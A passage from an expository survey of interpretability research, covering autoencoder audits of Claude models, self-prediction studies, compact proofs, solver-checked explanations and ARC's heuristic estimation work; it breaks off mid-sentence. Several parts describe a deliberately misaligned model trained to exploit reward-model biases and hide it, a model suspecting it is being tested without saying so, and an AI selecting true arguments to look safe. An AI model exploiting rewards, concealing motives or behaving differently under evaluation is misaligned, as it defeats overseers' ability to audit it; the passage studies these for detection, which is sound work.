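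In another test, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own answer. A graph of the active components, made with the same method as for the addition problem, also showed an early answer ending in 91 outweighing the tool's result.

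Descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected a test were harder to corroborate, since nobody has an independent record of the suspicion. The researchers counted a conversation as "aware" if any of 50 sampled descriptions indicated such a suspicion. More than 5% of conversations met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations also met it, both about designing evaluations.

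The researchers then made changes that ought to affect the model's suspicion. Adding a pattern associated with being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations in that experiment. These results support comparisons between sets of prompts, but they don't make an individual reading reliable. On a blackmail scenario, the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

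To have a known answer to check against, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly scored such recipes higher. Even without access to the training data, AI auditors with the autoencoder sometimes discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the biases. But they did not find significantly more of its odd habits than other auditors did.

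The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. They chose one near the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a component for reward-model bias. Autoencoders they trained on a later layer produced text about particular biases but not about reward models. An auditor who started with the later layer could easily have missed the motive.

### Insiders and outsiders

If a model has access to its own internal states, it should know things about itself that an equally informed outsider doesn't. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour. They trained each model on the same number of hypothetical questions about Llama, which ran into the thousands. For example, a question might ask for the second letter of Llama's answer if it were asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount".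 If Llama would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u".

On unfamiliar sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, against 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Since each model had the advantage when predicting itself, general ability can't explain the difference. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

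In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had memorised.

The advantage disappeared when the task was more practical: predicting whether a model would change its answer after a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by starting the answer internally and reading the property from it. That would give the model real access to information an outsider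 lacks, but a model can predict its next word this way without knowing why it would choose that word.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possibility. Two models may predict each other poorly because their training differed, so a fairer comparison would use a closely related model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, and scored the descriptions out of 100 against those from an existing interpretability tool. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but the older, closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 at first, then 74.1 after the researchers trained a translation between the two models'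 activations.

Li, Guo and colleagues attribute their results partly to privileged access, but these scores suggest that having similar activations matters more than being the same model. The scores also depend on the tool that supplied the reference descriptions, and that tool may be wrong.

Later tests of more ordinary behaviour are mostly discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The other model predicted these effects as well as the model giving the answers did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict more of it. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. By contrast, Mayne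 and colleagues found that self-explanations helped readers slightly more than another model's explanations did.

If a model beats a well-matched outsider, it is using some information the outsider lacks. Its individual reports can still be unreliable: Llama was wrong about itself more than half the time even when it beat the outsider. A model that only ties may also be correct, because the outsider may have reached the same right answer from the evidence.

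### Information already in the text

The same comparison can show whether a description of an activation reveals anything beyond the text the model was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two tools that predate natural language autoencoders. The standard tests asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations, and the same language model also scored 64% when given only the text and the question. With another model, the score was 61% from the activations and 68% from the text alone. A tool can therefore pass these tests without revealing anything about the network beyond what a reader could have guessed from the text.

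The researchers then invented people with made-up attributes, such as a favourite food, and trained the target model on them. The model that wrote the descriptions had never encountered these people, and both tools scored zero. When the researchers reversed the arrangement, so that only the describing model knew about the people, the tools gave the "correct" attribute in 12% to 50% of cases. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target model had never learned the facts, so its activations couldn't have supplied them.

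In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. This avoids a mismatch in knowledge between the two but makes it harder to tell which one a claim comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the tests they used to track training. In the experiment with the misaligned Haiku, the model that was copied had already learned about the invented Oxford study. When a description named the study, the verbalizer might have read the name from the activation or supplied it from its own weights. Either would help an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden motive, but only the first would show that the model was representing the study as it added chocolate to a recipe.

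## Turning an explanation into a proof about the model

Most tests check an explanation on a sample of inputs, so it may not hold on the rest. A proof could cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an explanation of a network to prove that the network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. A better explanation should allow a proof of a higher share, or of the same share with less computation.

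The proof comes from a program, V, which takes the network's parameters θ and the explanation E and returns a number:

V(θ, E) ≤ the network's true accuracy

Researchers prove once, by ordinary mathematics, that this inequality holds for every network. The proof about a particular network consists of that argument and a record of V running on that network. The record is by far the longer part, so they measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic V does. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the inequality must hold even if the explanation is false. A wrong explanation may then make the guarantee useless but can't make it false, much as a faulty search program can't make Lean's kernel accept an invalid proof.

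Two versions of V need no explanation. The vacuous verifier always returns 0, a lower bound on accuracy that holds for any network and takes no computation to find. The brute-force verifier runs the network on every possible input and returns the exact accuracy, but it takes the most computation. An explanation is useful if it leads to a guarantee near the true accuracy with much less computation than brute force.

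This gives an explanation two scores: the tightness of its guarantee and the computation needed to get it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a tighter guarantee usually takes more computation. One explanation is clearly better than another if it gives a tighter guarantee with the same computation. If it gives a tighter guarantee but needs more computation, the method doesn't settle which is better. The method also sets no passing threshold for either score.

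### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried the idea on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The task was to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Four numbers give 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and four was the most for which brute force could check every input. Ten numbers would give more than a billion billion inputs.

The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs. They examined one closely and found a simple method, and measurements on the others agreed with it. The network gives each number in the input an attention weight and copies the numbers it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 29, 29, 30, 29, the 30 gets 3.4 units of attention and the three 29s get 3 units in total, so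 the 30 narrowly outweighs them.

With this structure, V has to consider at most 64³ combinations of three numbers instead of 64⁴ inputs. The output is a mixture of contributions weighted by attention, so the network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones. These keep the largest number and the last number and contain at most one other. For the input 5, 17, 30, 12, the simpler inputs contain 30, 12 and either 5 or 17.

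Other proofs go further and avoid even the combinations of three. They keep only the main pattern in each part of the network and treat what is left as noise, which V assumes will always do as much damage as it could. The team wrote 102 versions of V and ran them on all 151 networks. A few of the results show the trade-off:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
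| Brute force | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Main patterns plus worst-case noise | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues also estimated how much of each network a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion, because there are 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs. The proof that uses combinations of three leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave about 8,000 or fewer. Shorter proofs were therefore associated with more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

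The networks were all nearly perfect, so a guarantee of 70% mostly reflects the limits of the proof. The main obstacle was the noise. When the team simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. The errors mostly don't combine this way, but nobody had a short argument for why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases none exists.

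### Three accounts of the same networks

Compact proofs had a harder test in a dispute about networks that combine rearrangements. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form what mathematicians call the group S₅. Given two rearrangements, x and y, the network has to name the rearrangement z that has the same effect as doing y and then x. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues examined small networks trained on such tasks. In their account, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and picks the answer whose own matrix best matches the product. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and described a different algorithm. They found that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and responds almost identically to all members of a class. For example,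 a neuron might be inactive exactly when the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to place 3. When it is active, it raises the scores of answers that send object 1 somewhere else.

Both teams had evidence, and Stander and colleagues had even tested their account by intervening on the network, with results that agreed with it. But Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated those interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm. The original results were therefore only weak support for the account, although contrary results could have been strong evidence against it.

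Wu and colleagues then looked for structure that both teams had missed. In the simplest version of what they found, the network assigns a number to each of the five places. To test whether object 1 ends up at place 3, it compares the place to which y moves object 1 with the place whose contents x moves to place 3. If these are the same place, object 1 ends up at place 3. A neuron subtracts one place's number from the other's, so it outputs 0 when the places match. If the neuron is active, the places don't match, and it lowers the score of every answer that would send object 1 to place 3. There is one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of object and place. If the five numbers are all different, at least one active neuron lowers the score of each wrong answer, and none lowers the score of the right one.

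Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron has the form they describe exactly when it has both the matrix property that Chughtai's team found and the coset property that Stander's team found. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had no precise account of how the neurons combine. The new account also explains why, in the 2023 results, networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. Under the new account, the more common kind needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100.

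To test their explanation, they turned it into a version of V that works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network's score for the right answer beats its next-best score.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

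If the right answer wins by 10 points in the idealised network, and the gap between any two scores differs by at most 7 points in the real network, the right answer must also win in the real one. The idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so V can find the margin for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements by running it on just one.

They applied this to 100 networks. On average, brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and the new proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The average guaranteed accuracy over all 100 was 50.4%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of object and place had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

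The earlier accounts gave no useful guarantee. A proof based on cosets returned 0% for every network, because the possible difference between the real and idealised networks always exceeded the margin. The matrix account left the crucial multiplication step as a black box. Wu and colleagues don't treat the 0% as a refutation of the coset account, since it contains true observations. They had to turn an informal explanation into a program, and may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary.

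That makes a high guarantee much more informative than a low one, and it means the method only partly settled the dispute. It confirmed the third account for about half of the networks, and the failures exposed gaps that its authors might otherwise have missed. Saving 1.45 seconds matters little in itself, but the saving would grow with the size of the group, because the time brute force takes rises with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the time the new proof takes rises with the square.

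### From toy tasks to a language model

In all this work people had to write V by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations of many layers as combinations of features from a single list. The proof follows the features through the network and keeps track of how far the real activations could have strayed from the crosscoder's version. If εₗ is the largest possible error at layer l, and Kₗ is the most by which that layer can magnify an error, then:

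εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l)

Suppose that each layer can double an error and adds 0.1 of its own. The upper limit on the error is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem of error limits growing with depth.

The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave a meaningful guarantee only for individual layers of one type. Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. A penalty during the crosscoder's training reduced this overlap. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 92% with a 25% larger reconstruction error. Less overlap may help later proofs, but as of June 2026 the automatic method could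 not prove anything useful about a complete language model.

Another difficulty with language models is that nobody has a formal definition of an honest or helpful reply. Finding the largest number and combining rearrangements both have exact right answers, so V can count how many the model gets right. A proof about a language model could still establish a limit on how badly it predicts the next word in a given set of texts.

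### Features that guarantee a decision

A proof can also concern a single decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, explain a classification by finding a set of input features that is sufficient for it. This means that if those features keep their values, the classification stays the same whatever values the others take. With S for the set, x for the original input and z for any alternative, the condition is:

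f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x), for every allowed z

The set of all features always meets this condition and explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 2 points for owning a home, 1 for a steady job and 1 for a clean credit record, and approves a loan at 2 points. An applicant with all three is approved with 4 points. To see whether some features are sufficient, hold them fixed and assume the worst about the others:

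| Features held fixed | Lowest possible score | Is approval guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Home, job and record | 4 | Yes |
| Home | 2 | Yes |
| Job and record | 2 | Yes |
| Job | 1 | No |
| Record | 1 | No |

The usual procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. If it tries the home first, it drops the home and must then keep both the job and the record. If it tries the home last, it drops the other two and keeps the home. Both results are minimal, meaning that no other feature can be dropped, so the applicant could get two different explanations of the same decision, each with a proof. Choosing the smallest set would select the home here, but if each feature were worth 1 point, any two would be sufficient and the three pairs would tie. These explanations are therefore not identifiable, even though a program can prove each one correct.

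For a real network, a program called a solver has to do the checking. It searches for values of the free features that would change the classification, and either finds some, proves that there are none, or runs out of time. To make this manageable, researchers usually let the free features vary only within a limited distance of their original values, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

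The proofs are useful because faster methods often pick features that aren't sufficient. Bassan and colleagues compared their results with Anchors and SIS, two popular tools that search for sufficient features by sampling. The features Anchors picked were sufficient for 25% of images of handwritten digits, 3% of everyday objects and 17% of traffic signs. SIS did worse on all three. Anchors took about half a second per digit, while the solver took about two minutes per digit and almost three hours per traffic sign.

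That was already much faster than earlier provable methods. Bassan and colleagues cut the computing time by 36% to 56% by first merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network produces a range for each score that includes the original network's score, so any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is sufficient for the original. In their three-feature example, fixing one feature left the merged network with scores of 4 to 28 for one class and 17 to 59 for the other. These ranges overlap, so the result was inconclusive. When they separated one of the merged neurons again, the ranges became 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, proving that the one feature was sufficient.

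*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) made the search up to 16 times faster on small networks, partly by reusing work from one query in the next. It also tested networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with 0. Under the standard definition, a feature has to stay in the explanation if the solver runs out of time before showing that it can be left out. For handwritten digits, the explanations took about four hours each and contained an average of 452 of the image's 784 pixels. The solver had found no change that would alter the classification, so nobody could tell which of the 452 pixels mattered.

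They then reported the unsettled pixels separately and let them vary too while checking the others. The explanations took about 74 minutes. On average, they contained 207 pixels that demonstrably altered the classification when changed along with the free pixels, and 249 that remained unsettled. Reporting the unsettled pixels separately is more honest, but it makes the explanation depend on the solver and its time limit as well as on the network.

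### Circuits that a solver can check

Solvers can also check circuits. A circuit that matches the network on a sample of inputs may fail on nearly identical ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) joins a network to a copy of its proposed circuit, feeds both the same input, and uses a solver to check whether any input in a continuous region could make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Sampling could not cover such a region, because it contains infinitely many inputs.

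In tests on small image classifiers, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, depending on the dataset. All of the circuits found with the solver did, because the search removed a component only after proving that the circuit would stay within the tolerance without it. The solver's circuits were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a third of a second for sampling.

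Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things for a circuit. In their toy network, six components contribute to the output, but the first could produce it alone. A circuit made of the first three also works, and it is minimal in the sense that removing any one of them breaks it. But the second and third can be removed together, because those two only cancel each other out. The researchers identify four increasingly strict kinds of minimality, and the strictest takes the longest to establish.

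Language models are harder for solvers because attention multiplies activations by one another. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, succeeded with a model about the size of GPT-2 small, but only after changing it. The model had to close a quotation with either a single or a double quotation mark. Somani first tried to find an exact circuit without rebuilding any attention heads, the components that move information between words. A circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, a circuit was right on all 512 prompts only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

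Somani had already replaced some of the model's standard operations with ones that a solver can handle, and removed the steps that rescale its activations. The next step was to replace two attention heads with short programs and adjust only the parameters that carry the programs' output, keeping all the others frozen. The result was a circuit with three connections and one program head. The checker proved four things about it for 1,280 listed prompts:

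- It chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant content don't affect its choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least some prompts.
- Small disturbances to its final activations don't change its choice.

The full check took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have established the first result, but the last result needs a proof because there are infinitely many possible disturbances.

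Somani notes that the proof concerns the altered model and doesn't show that the original contained such a circuit. In Somani's words, "we must build the object we can verify". The proof covers only the listed prompts, and the solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Even in the altered model, disabling both program heads leaves 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because another route through the network also produces them. The certificate is correct, but the circuit it describes isn't the only reason the model gets the answers right.

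A solver can also disprove an explanation. In another experiment, Somani used a small network to imitate a circuit from an earlier study and proposed a program to explain it. The program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a short input for which the circuit produced a single quotation mark and the program produced a double one.

### Why the checking is hard

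Proving that a set of features is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample. For neural networks, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can complete every such search in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) contrasts neural networks with decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple questions. A program can quickly find a minimal sufficient set for a decision tree, but the task is NP-hard for neural networks.

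These results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and which AI systems refuted in October 2026. They concern the worst case, and solvers often finish much sooner. But the timeouts on networks with 230,000 ReLUs show that the difficulty is also practical, and those networks are tiny compared with current language models.

Requiring an explanation to hold only for realistic inputs can make it harder to find. Amir and colleagues imagine a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A set of pixels counts as sufficient only if no change to the other pixels changes the answer, even a change that turns the image into a cat. Most users would want to exclude such images, but that requires a second model to recognise which images are realistic. If this model is a neural network, finding an explanation becomes NP-hard,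 even though the classifier is still a simple tree.

### Short proofs and understandable ones

Amir and colleagues build on a proposal to call a type of model interpretable if a program can compute explanations of it efficiently. This definition lets mathematicians prove theorems about interpretability, but it doesn't measure how hard the explanations are for a reader to understand. A decision tree with 100,000 branches would count as interpretable, although nobody could understand the whole tree.

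Compact proofs have a similar weakness. The length of a proof depends on the prover's skill as well as on how well anyone understands the network. In the work on the largest of four numbers, one algebraic trick raised the guarantee from 35% to 70% without making the proof much longer. The team knew where to use the trick because they knew which parts of the network barely vary, but someone with the same understanding and less skill at algebra would have got a guarantee half as large. Gross and colleagues could learn some facts about the networks from their proofs, such as that one component hardly depends on the last number in the input, but they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They had already found the explanation by ordinary inspection of the network, and they used the proofs to measure how much of the network's accuracy it could account for.

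## Checking arguments that fall short of proof

Compact proofs lose much of their strength because they must hold even if errors combine in the most damaging way. Someone making an ordinary estimate would assume that errors with no known connection mostly cancel out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on making AI systems safe, wants to make this kind of estimation as exact as formal logic made proof. A program could then work out what an explanation of a network implies about the network's behaviour, without needing a proof.

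### The presumption of independence

Christiano and colleagues introduce the idea with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, the chance that both are prime would be 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,239. Multiplying the two probabilities relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until somebody points out a relation.

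Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime in several ways. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and is twice as likely to be prime as a random number, which doubles the estimate. Other divisors lower it. The chance that neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, but it would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 if the two were independent, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. For 5 the factor is 15/16, and it gets closer to 1 for larger primes. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, raising it to about 6,917.

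The true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because the calculation uses 1/ln N, the density of primes near N, for every number up to N, although smaller numbers are prime more often. Using 1/ln x for each x instead gives about 8,248, within about 1% of the true count.

The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts about 5,239 pairs of primes up to a million, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for bad luck but not for a relation that nobody had noticed yet, so a heuristic argument, unlike a proof, stays open to revision.

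Some relations are much harder to notice. A similar argument gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, although it has none. The argument predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, so by its estimate the probability of finding none is only about 5%, which is weak evidence of a mistake. The argument misses a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. A careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

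Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think that such arguments are remarkably good guides. They sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since nobody has a formal standard for what makes a heuristic argument valid.

### An estimator in place of a verifier

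A heuristic estimator is the program that would supply that standard. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. It differs from a proof verifier in several ways:

| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A statement and one candidate proof | An expression and any number of arguments |
| Output | "Proved", "disproved" or "?" | Always an estimate |
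| Output without a valid argument | "?" | A default estimate |
| Effect of further arguments | None, once there is a proof | They may change the estimate |

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of 20 digits, where each is the sixth digit after the decimal point of one of the square roots √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5 and the estimated sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

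The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments there are.
- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
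- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They could state two of them only informally, because nobody had defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

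Their best candidate was cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe how quantities vary, alone or together, and include averages, variances and covariances. The method calculates some of them and sets the rest to zero. It has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative. Since X and Z both follow Y closely, 0.81 would be a better guess, and it gives a possible average of 0.42. The same problem occurs with relations among more quantities, and they knew of no repair for those cases that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

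The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it were predictable that the next argument would raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The requirement is then:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the digits example, this requirement means that before any proofs arrive, the best guess for the estimate after the proof about √101 is still 90. Probability theory has a similar law for averages. However, a programmer could easily satisfy the requirement by adding a special rule for expressions that contain G.

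Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried requiring that an estimator's real errors, over a known range of problems, be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They tested this on the average product of several normally distributed quantities, and proved that finding a linear estimator that meets the requirement is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Approximate versions were feasible under some assumptions, but the researchers left the general case open.

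### Valid arguments that mislead

A proof shows that its statement is true, no matter who wrote it, but a valid heuristic argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nobody knows which. The estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

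With more numbers, someone can exploit this. If 50 numbers are +1 and 50 are −1, their sum is 0, but a person who reveals only the positive ones, each with a correct proof, can push the estimate up to 50.

Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. In a simplified version of one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, each of 600 numbers has a one-in-three chance of being 2 and is otherwise −1, so the estimate of their total counts each unseen number as 0, the average. One debater wants a high estimate and reveals only 2s, while the other wants a low one and reveals only −1s. Each 2 raises the estimate more than each −1 lowers it, so after 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, although the true total is very likely to be much closer to 0.

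Anyone using arguments from an untrusted source therefore has to consider how the source chose them, and an estimator that takes only the arguments as input can't do this. For example, an AI system supplying arguments about its own behaviour could select true ones that make it look safe. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was limited to badly behaved quantities. If it affected arbitrary ones, they wrote, it would call the whole project into question.

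### The no-coincidence principle

An estimator of this kind can succeed only if there are arguments to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle that would guarantee that they exist: whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

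In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that, up to a given number, there are usually slightly more primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave 1. The heuristic reason is that the square of any odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers together are evenly divided between the two remainders, more of the primes alone must leave 3.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns Gowers's idea into a conjecture about circuits, which are fixed sequences of simple operations on bits. A circuit is reversible if every operation can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

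The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that takes C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, there is some π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means the time or length grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. The advice serves as an explanation, because it has to identify whatever makes the circuit special.

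P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit, which can be treated as a random shuffle of all the possible strings of bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and about 1,024 of them should give an output ending in ten zeros. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because an input ending in zeros then gives an output ending in ones. The structure of this circuit is obvious, and the conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short piece of advice can convey.

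The advice only has to make P plausible. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The same calculation now puts the chance of P at about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind will have P for no further reason, and V has to accept them, so it will also accept similar circuits that lack P.

This tolerance for error makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. A question is in NP if a "yes" always has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if a "no" always has one. A single input can show that a circuit lacks P, but showing that it has P seems to require ruling out 2²ⁿ inputs.

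If every circuit with P had a short proof of P, there would also be a short proof for every circuit that never outputs 1, and proving that a circuit never outputs 1 is a standard hard problem in coNP. For any circuit D that turns n bits into one bit, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. It changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z otherwise. An input with only zeros in z then gives an output with only zeros in z exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. ARC points out that changing 99% to 100%, so that V never makes a mistake, would turn the conjecture into NP = coNP.

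ARC discarded two earlier versions. One was about circuits that output a single bit and always output 1. A verifier could have passed without an explanation by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting it if every output was 1. Many kinds of random circuit also output the same bit for almost every input, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. The other version was about circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, because an all-zero output could be too rare to find, but random circuits still behaved too differently from random functions. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems, though ARC admits that somebody may find another trick.

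The AI results of autumn 2026 don't seem to have settled the conjecture. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis produced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, but they still don't run in polynomial time. ARC suspects the conjecture can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. It hopes instead to find a specific verifier that people have good reason to believe in.

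### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a test that it could apply to actual algorithms. The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes that a good explanation should allow an estimate at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. Its "matching sampling principle" is that every network design has an estimator, and every network of that design has an explanation π about as long as its list of parameters or shorter, such that for any ε the estimator:

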